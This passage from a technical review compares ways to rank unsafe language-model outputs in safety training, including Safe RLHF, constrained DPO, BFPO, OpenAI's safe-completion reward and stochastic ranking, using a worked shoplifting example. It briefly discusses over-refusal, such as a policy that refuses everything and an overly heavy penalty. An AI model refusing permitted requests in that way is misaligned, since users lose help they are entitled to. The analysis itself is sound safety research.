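In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had people compare pairs of short clips from a car-racing game and give a reason for each choice. They ranked hitting another car as the worst fault, followed by driving over a pothole and then straying onto the grass. The worst fault in either clip sets the strength of the preference label, so if a car hits another one while on the grass, only the crash counts.

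The label is a target probability. In the simplest case, the researchers suggest 1 for a choice made on safety grounds and 0.75 for any other choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points between the two scores. No finite gap reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

The person still chooses the winner, so severity affects only how strong the label is. If both clips contain a crash, the label is as strong as it would be if the winning clip were clean. With a language model, a slight preference between two dangerous answers would push their scores apart as strongly as a preference for a refusal over a dangerous answer.

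The researchers also describe a version that asks only whether each clip is safe. If neither is, the person doesn't choose between them and the label is 0.5, a tie. The pair still affects training, because the loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. For A and B, this label would train the reward model to score a full guide to shoplifting the same as a vague hint.

### A small reward for some unsafe answers

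Severity is not the only possible basis for ranking unsafe outputs. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, trained reasoning models to write a short safety analysis between their reasoning and their final answer. Their reward has four tiers:

| Final answer | Safety analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Present | w_a, plus up to 2 for thorough safety reasoning |
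| Safe | Absent | w_b |
| Unsafe | Present | w_c |
| Unsafe | Absent | 0 |

The weights satisfy w_a > w_b > w_c, so every safe answer ranks above every unsafe one. Among unsafe answers, one with an analysis ranks above one without, however harmful each is. An answer that analysed the danger and then gave full bomb-making instructions would rank above one that skipped the analysis and gave a vague hint.

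These cases may rarely have reached training. For each of 20,000 jailbreak prompts, the team sampled four answers and kept the prompt only if the best and worst rewards differed by at least a threshold, δ. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards became a DPO pair. If all four answers were unsafe, their rewards could differ by at most w_c, so a pair of unsafe answers could be used for training only if w_c was at least δ.

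Averaged over four models, the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts fell from 27.2% to 11.7% after the models learned to write the analysis, and then to 7.8% after DPO. The refusal rate on harmless questions hardly changed, from 3.5% before training to 3.6% after. Miao and colleagues did not test the tiers separately, so the small reward for unsafe answers may have contributed nothing to these results.

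### Whether one number can hold the order

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward for each output. Suppose helpfulness, h, runs from 0 to 10 and severity, L, comes in whole-number levels, with 0 for safe. The reward h − 11L then always ranks the output with the lower level first, because each extra level subtracts 11 points and helpfulness can add at most 10. Any weight above 10 works. If the violation scores in the shoplifting example are levels, S gets 1, B gets −17 and A gets −57. Within a level, the more helpful output ranks first. This is a lexicographic rule, which uses the second criterion only to break ties on the first.

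With continuous severity, no fixed weight is large enough to ensure the smaller violation always wins. At a weight of 11, an output with severity 2.5 and helpfulness 10 scores −17.5, which beats the −22 of an output with severity 2 and helpfulness 0. At a weight of 1,000, the same problem remains for smaller differences, since a severity gap of 0.005 lowers the score by only 5 points and helpfulness can still outweigh it.

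A cleverer formula can't solve this either. Each severity would need its own stretch of the number line, running from its least helpful output to its most helpful one, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch did. But severity can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so not every severity can have its own stretch. In practice, a computer stores severity to a limited number of decimals, so a large enough weight could work, but it would have to be enormous.

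This problem arises only from using helpfulness to break ties between unsafe outputs. Deb's own rules avoid it because they ignore the objective when comparing two infeasible designs. A reward of h for safe outputs and −v for unsafe ones reproduces his order exactly, even when v is continuous.

Ranking outputs correctly does not guarantee the same priority over policies. Suppose one policy always refuses, with a helpfulness of 1. Another always gives answers with a helpfulness of 5, but a tenth of them break the rules at level 1. With the reward h − 11L, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 5 − 1.1 = 3.9. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it would favour the second policy, even though each of its unsafe outputs ranks far below a refusal.

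*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) applies the priority to whole policies instead. Its algorithms look for the policies that do best on the first reward, then choose the best of these on the second. One version improves the second reward while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level it has reached. If the first reward falls, its weight rises. Each update still uses a weighted sum, but the weights change during training.

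*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier methods of this kind as heuristics without guarantees. The Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation by the values of the situations that can follow it, does not apply to these methods. Skalse and colleagues do prove that their algorithms converge under certain conditions. For one family of algorithms, the tolerance has to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which a developer usually can't know in advance.

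They also tested the algorithms with safety as the first reward. In a grid with unsafe squares, the safest algorithm never earned any of the second reward, much like a model that refuses everything. In a simulated road junction, no algorithm crashed less often than a random driver, but all of them got better at reaching the destination. The researchers call this failing gracefully. If a language model cannot yet avoid unsafe answers to some prompt, training could similarly make those answers more helpful, which would make the failure worse if the prompt asks how to hurt someone.

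### When the difference is too small to measure

The rule that the smaller violation wins depends on accurate violation scores. Suppose one unsafe output has a true severity of 2.0 and a helpfulness of 2, and another has a severity of 2.1 and a helpfulness of 9. If each severity score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the scores rank the milder output first only 53% of the time. The rule's choice is then almost random, and it ignores the seven-point difference in helpfulness. For A and B, whose severities differ by 4, scores with the same error would give the correct order 99.8% of the time.

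One remedy is to ignore small differences in severity and let helpfulness decide those pairs, but this can produce circular rankings. Suppose three unsafe outputs have severities 2, 3 and 4 and helpfulness 1, 5 and 9, and severity differences of 1 or less are ignored. The second output beats the first and the third beats the second because they are more helpful, but the first beats the third because it is less severe. No set of scores can match all three results. The epsilon method avoids this problem because it compares each violation with a fixed limit.

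Sorting severities into broad levels also avoids circular rankings. Two outputs with nearly equal severity would still get different levels if they fell on either side of a boundary, but fewer comparisons would depend on noise. A reward such as h − 11L would then work.

Both remedies assume that, among equally unsafe outputs, the more helpful one is better. Deb and Agrawal could ignore this question because nobody builds an infeasible design, but a user can act on a language model's unsafe output. If the request is harmful, as with shoplifting, a more helpful answer probably does more harm. If the request is an innocent tax question and both answers contain a slur, the one that gets the tax right is better. Helpfulness should count in favour of an unsafe output only when the harm does not come from fulfilling the request.

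### Ranking the less helpful output first

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) ranks unsafe outputs lower if they are helpful. Its full order, from best to worst, is safe and helpful, safe and unhelpful, unsafe and unhelpful, unsafe and helpful. The method requires a safe-or-unsafe label for each output and a helpfulness ranking for each pair, but no severity scores.

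The method, BFPO, gives each pair a number, g, for how strongly training should favour the more helpful output:

g = 1.5 × I(more helpful) − 0.5 × I(less helpful) − α

Here I is 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one, and α is a constant. If g is negative, the less helpful output should win.

| More helpful output | Less helpful output | g with α = 0 | g with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 0.5 |
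| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 | −1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | −0.5 |

Training divides the policy's odds of producing the more helpful output over the less helpful one by the reference model's odds. It then moves the log of this ratio towards g/τ, where τ is another constant. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.01 and α to 0.5, so the target for a both-unsafe pair is −50, which pushes the policy very strongly towards the less helpful output. With α at 0, the target is 0, which keeps the policy's odds equal to the reference model's.

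In a test on Mistral-7B, 95.2% of answers to prompts seeking harmful content were harmless when α was 0.5, compared with 92.9% when α was 0. Helpfulness was also slightly higher at 0.5. But the constant lowers g for every kind of pair, as the table shows, and it doubles the push against an unsafe output that is more helpful than a safe one. That alone could explain the improvement, even if the both-unsafe pairs had no effect.

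BFPO and Deb's rules rank A and B the same way, since B is both milder and less helpful. They differ when the less helpful output is the worse violation. For example, the shoplifter might get either B's vague tip or a refusal that includes a violent threat. Most people would call the threat worse, but BFPO would rank it above the tip because it is less useful to the shoplifter. BFPO would also rank incoherent harmful outputs above coherent ones, which is reasonable for bomb-making but not for abuse.

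Liang and colleagues came closest to comparing the two orders directly, by testing BFPO alongside DPO-safe-first. GPT-4o rated safe-first as more harmless on all three models, by 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 10, and as slightly more helpful. This would be expected if unhelpfulness were only a rough guide to how mild an unsafe output is, since safe-first used the annotators' actual harm rankings. However, the result is weak evidence about how to rank two unsafe outputs, because Liang and colleagues had rewritten BFPO's loss in the form of DPO's, and the two methods also weighted pairs with a safe output differently.

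## Can one score trade helpfulness against violation?

A penalty method allows helpfulness to make up for a violation, which Deb's rules never do. It multiplies an output's violation score, v, by a penalty weight, w, and subtracts the result from the output's helpfulness score, h, to get a single ranking score: h − w × v. An unsafe output can therefore rank above a safe one if it is helpful enough and its violation is mild enough.

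Coello Coello describes penalties as the most common way to handle constraints in evolutionary algorithms and traces the idea to Courant in the 1940s. Penalties also produce the single reward that reinforcement learning requires, but choosing the penalty weight is the hard part.

The simplest choice is a static penalty, which keeps the same weight throughout the search. Homaifar and colleagues proposed a version with a separate weight for each constraint at each level of violation. According to Coello Coello, this requires m(2l + 1) parameters for m constraints and l levels. For the 19 harm categories and three severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a developer would have to choose 133 parameters.

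### The weight at which a pair changes places

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, worked out what the weight does to a ranking. Suppose one candidate is better on the objective and worse on violation. There is then exactly one weight at which the two candidates change places, which Runarsson and Yao call the critical penalty coefficient. For language model outputs it is:

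critical weight = difference in helpfulness / difference in violation

In the shoplifting example, the full answer A (h = 9, v = 6) scores 4 points higher than the vague answer B (h = 5, v = 2) on both helpfulness and violation, so B overtakes A when the weight on violation passes 1. A falls below the refusal S (h = 1, v = 0) when the weight passes 8/6, or about 1.33, and B falls below S when it passes 4/2, or 2.

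| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of S | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | A, B, S |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 | B, A, S |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, S, A |
| 2.5 | −6 | 0 | 1 | S, B, A |

If one output is better on both scores, the critical weight is negative and no penalty changes the order.

Runarsson and Yao use the term underpenalisation for a weight so low that the ranking follows the objective alone, and overpenalisation for a weight so high that it follows the violations alone. Here underpenalisation happens below 1 and overpenalisation above 2. Both are bad for an engineer. Coello Coello gives the usual advice, the minimum penalty rule, which is to set the penalty just above the level at which an infeasible design would come out best. The best design often lies on the edge of what the constraints allow, and a heavy penalty drives the search away from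 it. The search can also use infeasible designs to cross between separate feasible regions.

These reasons are weaker for a language model, which can nearly always refuse and so has less need of stepping stones. Overpenalisation is also less harmful than it sounds, because two safe outputs both have a violation of zero and are therefore ranked by helpfulness at any weight. A large weight is dangerous because it magnifies measurement errors. At a weight of 100, an error of 0.1 in the violation score of a safe answer lowers its combined score by 10 points, the whole range of the helpfulness scale.

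A weight that works for one set of outputs can also fail for the next. Runarsson and Yao note that the limits between under- and overpenalisation depend on the population and can move with every generation. If the policy produced an answer as helpful as B with a violation of only 0.1, that answer would rank above the refusal until the weight reached 40.

### When the mild violation comes first

At penalty weights between 1.33 and 2, the refusal scores higher than the full shoplifting guide (A) but lower than the vague tip (B). A developer who checked only the worst outputs would wrongly conclude that the weight was high enough.

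This happens because B gets a lot of helpfulness from a small violation. Going from S to B adds 2 points of helpfulness per point of violation, while going from B to A adds only 1. If B had a helpfulness of 3, these rates would be 1 and 1.5, and no weight would put B first. So the problem should be worst for requests where a hint is worth nearly as much as a full answer, and smaller where only complete instructions are useful, as with synthesizing a chemical weapon.

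Engineers often square the violation before applying the weight, as Runarsson and Yao did in their experiments. Squaring makes the problem worse. The violations of A and B become 36 and 4, and the critical weights change:

| Pair | Critical weight with v | Critical weight with v² |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.125 |
| A and S | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| B and S | 2 | 1 |

At any weight from 0.22 to 1, B now beats the refusal and A does not. The top of that range is 4.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.5 times before squaring, so a developer is more likely to guess a weight within it. Even the version of B with a helpfulness of 3 comes first at weights between 0.19 and 0.5, though it never did without squaring. Squaring suits a developer who can accept small violations but wants to rule out large ones.

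A developer can close the gap by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every unsafe output, however mild its violation. With a fixed penalty of 10, A scores −1 − 6w and B scores −5 − 2w, while S still scores 1. The refusal now ranks first at every weight, including zero. A and B still change places at a weight of 1, because the same penalty applies to both. The developer can therefore use the fixed penalty to separate safe outputs from unsafe ones and the weight to order the unsafe ones. The fixed penalty has to exceed the largest lead in helpfulness that an unsafe output can have over a safe one, which is 8 in this example.

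Coello Coello's survey contains a close precedent. Kazarlis and Petridis gave every infeasible solution a penalty made up of a constant plus an amount that depended on its violations. They multiplied the whole penalty by a factor that grew during the search, so it was small at first.

If a classifier wrongly marks a safe answer as unsafe, a fixed penalty takes all 10 points from it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the model replies that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The cost model of Dai and colleagues scored this harmless reply as unsafe, apparently because of its vocabulary. When all the outputs for a prompt are unsafe, a fixed penalty also doesn't help rank them, and it cancels out in training methods that score each output relative to the others.

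### A weight that changes during training

An engineer can also raise the weight on a schedule, which is called a dynamic penalty. In the version by Joines and Houck that Coello Coello describes, the weight at generation t is (C × t)^α. With C at 0.5 and α at 1, two of the settings they used, the weight is 0.5 in the first generation, 1.5 in the third and 2.5 in the fifth. The top-ranked shoplifting output would be A in the first generation, B in the third and S in the fifth, similar to how the top output changes as the epsilon method's tolerance shrinks.

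Runarsson and Yao expect such schedules to work when the best design without constraints is close to the best design with them. If the two are far apart, the low early weights send the search in the wrong direction. Harmful requests are a clear case, since the best answer is full compliance without safety rules but may be a refusal with them.

An adaptive penalty sets the weight according to how the search is going. Runarsson and Yao considered this the most promising kind, because the right weight differs between problems and nobody knows it beforehand. Dai and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in Safe RLHF.

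They start from a strict goal, which is to maximise the average reward for helpfulness while keeping the cost C of every output at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible output, so they replace the goal with a limit on the average cost. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the other two. The policy is then trained on a combination of reward and cost, which amounts to scoring each output as:

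(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

Here R is the output's helpfulness reward and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training adjusts. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the updates steady. After each step, λ changes by this rule:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − limit)

In the second and third rounds, α was 0.04. If λ is 1 and the average cost is 5 points over the limit, ln λ rises by 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22. If the average is 5 points under the limit, λ falls to 0.82. The weight therefore rises while the policy is too harmful. Once the policy is safe enough, the weight falls and helpfulness has more influence.

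Unlike the violation score v, the cost is negative for safe outputs. Suppose A and B cost 6 and 2 as before, and the refusal costs −4. The refusal then overtakes B at a weight of 0.67 and A at 0.8, while B overtakes A only at 1, so no weight puts B, the mild violation, first. The negative cost acts like a fixed penalty on unsafe outputs, except that its effect shrinks with λ and disappears when λ is zero.

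After three rounds, the share of responses to Dai and colleagues' test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. But each round also added new training data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the moving weight.

A comparison with fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but when GPT-4 compared the resulting models with the original model, neither balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the moving weight.

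It is surprising that no fixed weight did as well. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) prove in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, the best policy under an average-cost limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight. In theory, then, a moving weight is only a way to find the right fixed one. Perhaps the right weight lay between those that Dai and colleagues tried, or perhaps changing the weight during training helps the policy reach that optimum. Dai and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

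### What an average lets through

A limit on the average cost lets very safe outputs offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is still unsafe.

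By the same arithmetic, a limit on the average can allow many unsafe outputs. If every safe output has a violation score of −10 and every unsafe one has a score of 5, the average stays at or below zero even when two-thirds of the outputs are unsafe. Milder violations can make up a larger share, up to 91% if each unsafe output scores only 1. Lowering the limit from zero to −3 reduces these maximum shares to 47% and 64%.

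Peng and colleagues also started training from a model that already met the average-cost limit, although nearly half of its outputs were unsafe. Training with this limit did not make the model safer, because the model already satisfied it.

Their remedy is to set every negative cost to zero, so safe outputs can't offset unsafe ones. The penalty weight then keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as the policy produces any unsafe output. The first two measures in the table come from the cost model, and the last comes from GPT-4's judgments on a partly different set of prompts.

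| Starting model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, positive costs only | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, positive costs only | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

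On Alpaca-7B, the two methods reached similar average costs, but Safe RLHF produced more than twice as many unsafe outputs. Helpfulness rose slightly on both models under the new method and fell under Safe RLHF. The same cost model guided the training and judged the outputs, which could make both methods look better than they are, but GPT-4 ranked them the same way.

Setting safe costs to zero has a weakness, though. In the shoplifting example, the refusal loses the credit that kept it above B, so the vague tip again scores higher than the refusal until the weight passes 2. The rising weight should eventually pass 2 if the cap is high enough, but a very mild violation could stay above the refusal for the whole of training.

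Pandit and colleagues returned to a fixed weight. Their penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds its limit, and they prove how large the weight must be to keep the excess below any chosen amount. For helpfulness between 0 and 10, keeping the excess below 0.1 takes a weight of 100. In practice they used a moderate weight without calculating this bound. They acknowledge that the method still limits the average cost, not the cost of each output.

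Their cost model may do more than their penalty to limit safety compensation. It gives each output a cost between 0 and 1, so a safe output can't earn a large credit against unsafe ones. With a limit of 0.1 on the average cost, and with safe outputs near 0 and unsafe ones near 1, only about a tenth of the outputs could be unsafe. But the model learns only from safe and unsafe labels. Two clearly unsafe outputs would both cost about 1, so the more helpful one would score higher, as the full guide would for the shoplifter's request.

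Other researchers have changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, but the limit still applies to expected cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) briefly describes RAD, a method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. This is closer to what is needed for safety compensation, because the distribution includes how often large costs occur.

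### Relabelling the pairs

Liu and colleagues adapted the moving weight to DPO. Since DPO has no reward to adjust, their method, Constrained DPO, changes the labels on the pairs instead. It works in four steps:

1. Reward and cost models score both outputs in every training pair, once, at the start.
2. For the current weight λ, the output with the higher value of r − λc becomes the winner, where r is its reward and c its cost.
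3. DPO trains the policy on the relabelled pairs.
4. The new policy answers 1,000 prompts four times each. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. The cycle then returns to the second step.

The label on a pair of unsafe outputs can therefore change during training. If the shoplifting scores were on the same scale as these rewards and costs, A would beat B when λ was below 1 and lose to it when λ was above 1.

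The label shows which response has the higher value, but not by how much. At a weight of 1.01, B leads A by only 0.04 points, but DPO receives the same label as it would at a weight of 100. The theory behind the method assumes that labels are drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so each response would be preferred about half the time in a near tie. To save computation, Liu and colleagues instead always chose the response with the higher value.

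With the limit set at zero, λ settled near 0.4. The table compares the result with those from a weight of 1 and from other models. The spread appears to be a standard deviation.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B after supervised training | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
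| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues call the model with λ at 0.4 optimal because it has the highest reward of any model that meets the limit, but they also say it gives more harmful responses than the model with λ at 1. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 49% of outputs would be unsafe with λ at 0.4, compared with 22% with λ at 1. When asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, the model with λ at 0.4 began by explaining how to find and scout a route, while the model with λ at 1 described import licences and customs clearance.

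A low weight also changes which output training favours when both are unsafe. At a weight of 0.4, the more harmful output scores higher whenever it has more than 0.4 points of extra reward for each extra point of cost. In the shoplifting example, A would score 6.6 and B 4.2, so training would favour the full guide over the vague tip while still meeting the average-cost limit.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

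OpenAI used a different formula for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that trains the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules, where earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for each output is:

r = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for an output that follows the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Borderline violations of low severity get values in between. The helpfulness score h can be high for an answer that does what the user asked, or for a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives.

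The table applies the formula to the shoplifting example, with invented scores and a second, more useful refusal.

| Output | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the full answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, the vague answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| S, the bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

If two unsafe outputs are both severe, the formula gives both zero, regardless of their helpfulness or any remaining difference in harm. If only one is severe, the milder one scores higher, as long as it is at all helpful. If both are mild, the more harmful one can score higher by being more helpful. For example, an output with h at 0.9 and s at 0.4 gets 0.36, more than B's 0.30.

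A mild violation can also outscore a refusal, as B outscores S here. This happens whenever the violation's safety score is greater than the refusal's helpfulness divided by the violation's helpfulness, which for B and S is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Since h can't exceed 1, a violation can't outscore a refusal if its safety score is lower than the refusal's helpfulness. Making refusals more helpful therefore guards against this. In one of the paper's training examples, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with a pair of earbuds. The model declines, explains the legal risk, and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

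The formula seems to have no penalty weight, but taking logarithms reveals one:

log r = log h − (−log s)

This is a penalty method with a weight of 1, in which the violation is −log s. With natural logarithms, the violation is 0 for a safe output, 0.51 at a safety score of 0.6, and infinite at zero. Helpfulness can therefore offset a mild violation but not a severe one. How heavily a violation counts now depends on the grader's scale. If the grader gave B a safety score of 0.1 instead of 0.6, B's reward would drop to 0.05 and the bare refusal would score higher.

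Where the policy draws the line matters as much as the formula. OpenAI also changed its rules on illegal behaviour, so that an output now breaks them only if it would materially help someone do harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is allowed. Some answers that would once have counted as mild violations now count as safe and can earn the full reward. But the model should refuse to give even general information to a user who states a harmful intention, such as the shoplifter.

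### The failures that remained

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The only difference was that one was trained to refuse and the other had safe-completion training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse, although these two differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers.

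In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intention was unclear and left them about as safe when it was plainly good or bad. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model replaced bare refusals with refusals that included explanations and alternatives. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on every type of prompt, by 9 percentage points where the intention was unclear and 10 where it was malicious.

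The remaining violations were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled comparison also showed a shift toward milder violations, both on these prompts and on the wider set.

The share of unsafe answers that are serious can mislead, however, because it also falls when a model adds mild violations. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 unsafe answers are serious. If training adds 60 mild violations and removes none of the serious ones, the serious share drops from 40% to 25%. Something like this may have happened in the controlled comparison. The new training slightly increased unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity, and Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity. A reward that gives mild violations partial credit would be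 expected to have this effect. It is unclear whether the partial credit caused it, because they did not train a version that gave every violation zero, and the new method also changed the supervised examples used before reinforcement learning.

Human ratings make it unlikely that extra mild violations explain the whole improvement. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, the share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training than with refusal training. This is a share of all answers, including safe ones, so adding mild violations could not have lowered it.

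## What would chance add to the ranking?

A penalty method needs a good weight, and the right weight varies between problems and between generations of the same search. In 2000, Runarsson and Yao proposed stochastic ranking, which needs no such weight. Each time the algorithm compares two candidates, it uses either the objective or the violation instead of adding them together, and a random number can decide which one it uses.

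The engineer still has to choose one setting, the probability P of comparing by the objective alone. Unlike a penalty weight, P doesn't depend on the units of the objective or the constraints, because each comparison uses only which of two values is larger.

### Sorting with a biased coin

The procedure resembles bubble sort, a simple method that passes repeatedly through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order.

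1. Put the candidates in a random order and look at the first two.
2. If both are feasible, compare them by the objective.
3. If at least one is infeasible, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below P, compare them by the objective alone. Otherwise, compare them by total violation alone.
4. Put the winner first, then move down one place and compare the next two neighbours. One pass through the whole list is a sweep.
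5. Repeat for as many sweeps as there are candidates, but stop early if a sweep changes nothing.

When P is 0, the violation determines every comparison that involves an infeasible candidate, as in Deb's rules, and when P is 1, the objective determines every comparison.

Step 3 uses chance whenever at least one of the two candidates is infeasible. P therefore also affects comparisons between feasible and infeasible candidates, although Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe it as a setting for comparing infeasible solutions. The feasible candidate wins if the two are compared by violation, but an infeasible one with a better objective value wins if they are compared by the objective. As a result, stochastic ranking regularly places infeasible candidates above feasible ones, which Deb's rules never do.

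Runarsson and Yao write a candidate's chance of winning one comparison as:

P × (chance of winning on the objective) + (1 − P) × (chance of winning on violation)

In the shoplifting example, the full answer A is the most helpful and most harmful, the refusal S is the least helpful and least harmful, and the vague answer B is in between. The two criteria therefore rank every pair in opposite orders. With P at 0.45, the less harmful output wins each comparison 55% of the time. After up to three sweeps from a random order, S comes first 39% of the time, B 33% and A 28%.

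A real search is less erratic, partly because a candidate that is better on both criteria wins whatever the random number is. A small bias can also build up in larger populations, since sorting 200 candidates can take 39,800 comparisons. Runarsson and Yao point out that a candidate with a 55% chance of winning each comparison becomes more likely to win a majority as the number of comparisons grows. The chance is 84% for 101 comparisons and 99.9% for 1,001. This describes a tally of wins better than a sort, in which one late comparison can still reverse two neighbours. But a reward model learns from something like a tally, so the point matters for language models.

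### Thirteen test functions

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 benchmark functions, with 30 runs on each. In every generation, they ranked 200 candidates and bred the next generation from the best 30. The runs lasted up to 1,750 generations, except on function g12, where they lasted 175.

With P at 0.45, the search found the optimum in all 30 runs on six functions. An earlier method by Koziel and Michalewicz, one of the strongest of its time, had never found the optimum on four of those six, even with four times as many evaluations. Changing P had these effects:

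| P | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Worse than at 0.45 on six functions, roughly the same on the other seven |
| 0.45 | Optimum in every run on six functions |
| 0.475 | Better than at 0.45 on most functions, but only 6 of 30 runs on g10 found anything feasible |
| Above 0.5 | Feasible solutions very hard to find on almost every function |

The best results came from values of P between 0.4 and 0.5, a narrow range, and the search can fail near the top of it. An increase of 0.025 helped on most functions but left 24 runs on g10 with no feasible solution. An engineer who sees such failures can lower P and run the search again.

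To test how much of the success came from the search algorithm itself, Runarsson and Yao also ran the same algorithm with the growing penalty of Joines and Houck in place of stochastic ranking. When the penalty weight grew in proportion to the generation number, stochastic ranking gave better results (best, median, mean and worst) on 10 of the 13 functions. When the weight grew with the square of the generation number, the penalty method was better on only one function.

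On g10, changing how fast the search adapted its mutation sizes also improved the results significantly, so the ranking was not responsible for all of the improvement. In a later paper, which Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello summarise, Runarsson and Yao added a new kind of mutation and concluded that a good constraint-handling method needs a suitable search algorithm.

### Infeasible solutions as bridges

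Ignoring violations almost half the time helps a search find feasible solutions. Runarsson and Yao's explanation is that the search can pass through infeasible solutions to reach feasible ones.

Suppose the feasible designs form two separate regions and the whole population is in the poorer one. Unless a single mutation jumps the gap, the search has to pass through designs that break a constraint. Under a strict rule, those designs lose to every feasible design and rarely become parents. With P at 0.45, an infeasible design with a good objective value wins nearly half of its comparisons with feasible neighbours. Some of these designs then become parents, and their offspring may land in the better region.

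The function g12 fits this explanation well. Its feasible region consists of many small, separate spheres, and the search did worse on it with P at 0 than at 0.45. However, four of the other five functions on which the strict rule did worse have equality constraints, so their feasible solutions lie on thin surfaces. Infeasible solutions probably help there by letting the search move through the space around a surface instead of slowly along it.

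A search can keep useful infeasible solutions without using chance. *A Fitness-assignment Method for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) keeps part of the population infeasible, even after the search has found plenty of feasible solutions, to get past infeasible barriers. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) uses a shrinking tolerance like that of the epsilon method. The tolerance covers about 80% of the leading candidates at the start, about 20% halfway through, and is zero for the last fifth of the run. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe a version of stochastic ranking that similarly lowers P during the run. All three methods use infeasible solutions to explore, but the two with schedules end with a strict preference for feasible ones.

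Later comparisons suggest that letting infeasible designs sometimes beat feasible ones matters more than doing so at random. *Comparison of Constraint-Handling Techniques for Metaheuristic Optimization* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) tested six methods 20 times each on the design of a pressure vessel. The mean error in cost was 169.3 for stochastic ranking, 171.9 for the epsilon method and 310.2 for Deb's rules. The best possible cost was about 6,060, and all six methods could find it, so the errors mainly reflect how quickly they got close. Stochastic ranking and the epsilon method both sometimes let infeasible designs win, and the difference of 2.6 between their mean errors means little over 20 runs.

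Stochastic ranking's advantage over Deb's rules also depends on the algorithm. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that stochastic ranking was not clearly better in one algorithm and that Deb's rules were more suitable in another.

### Ranking neural networks

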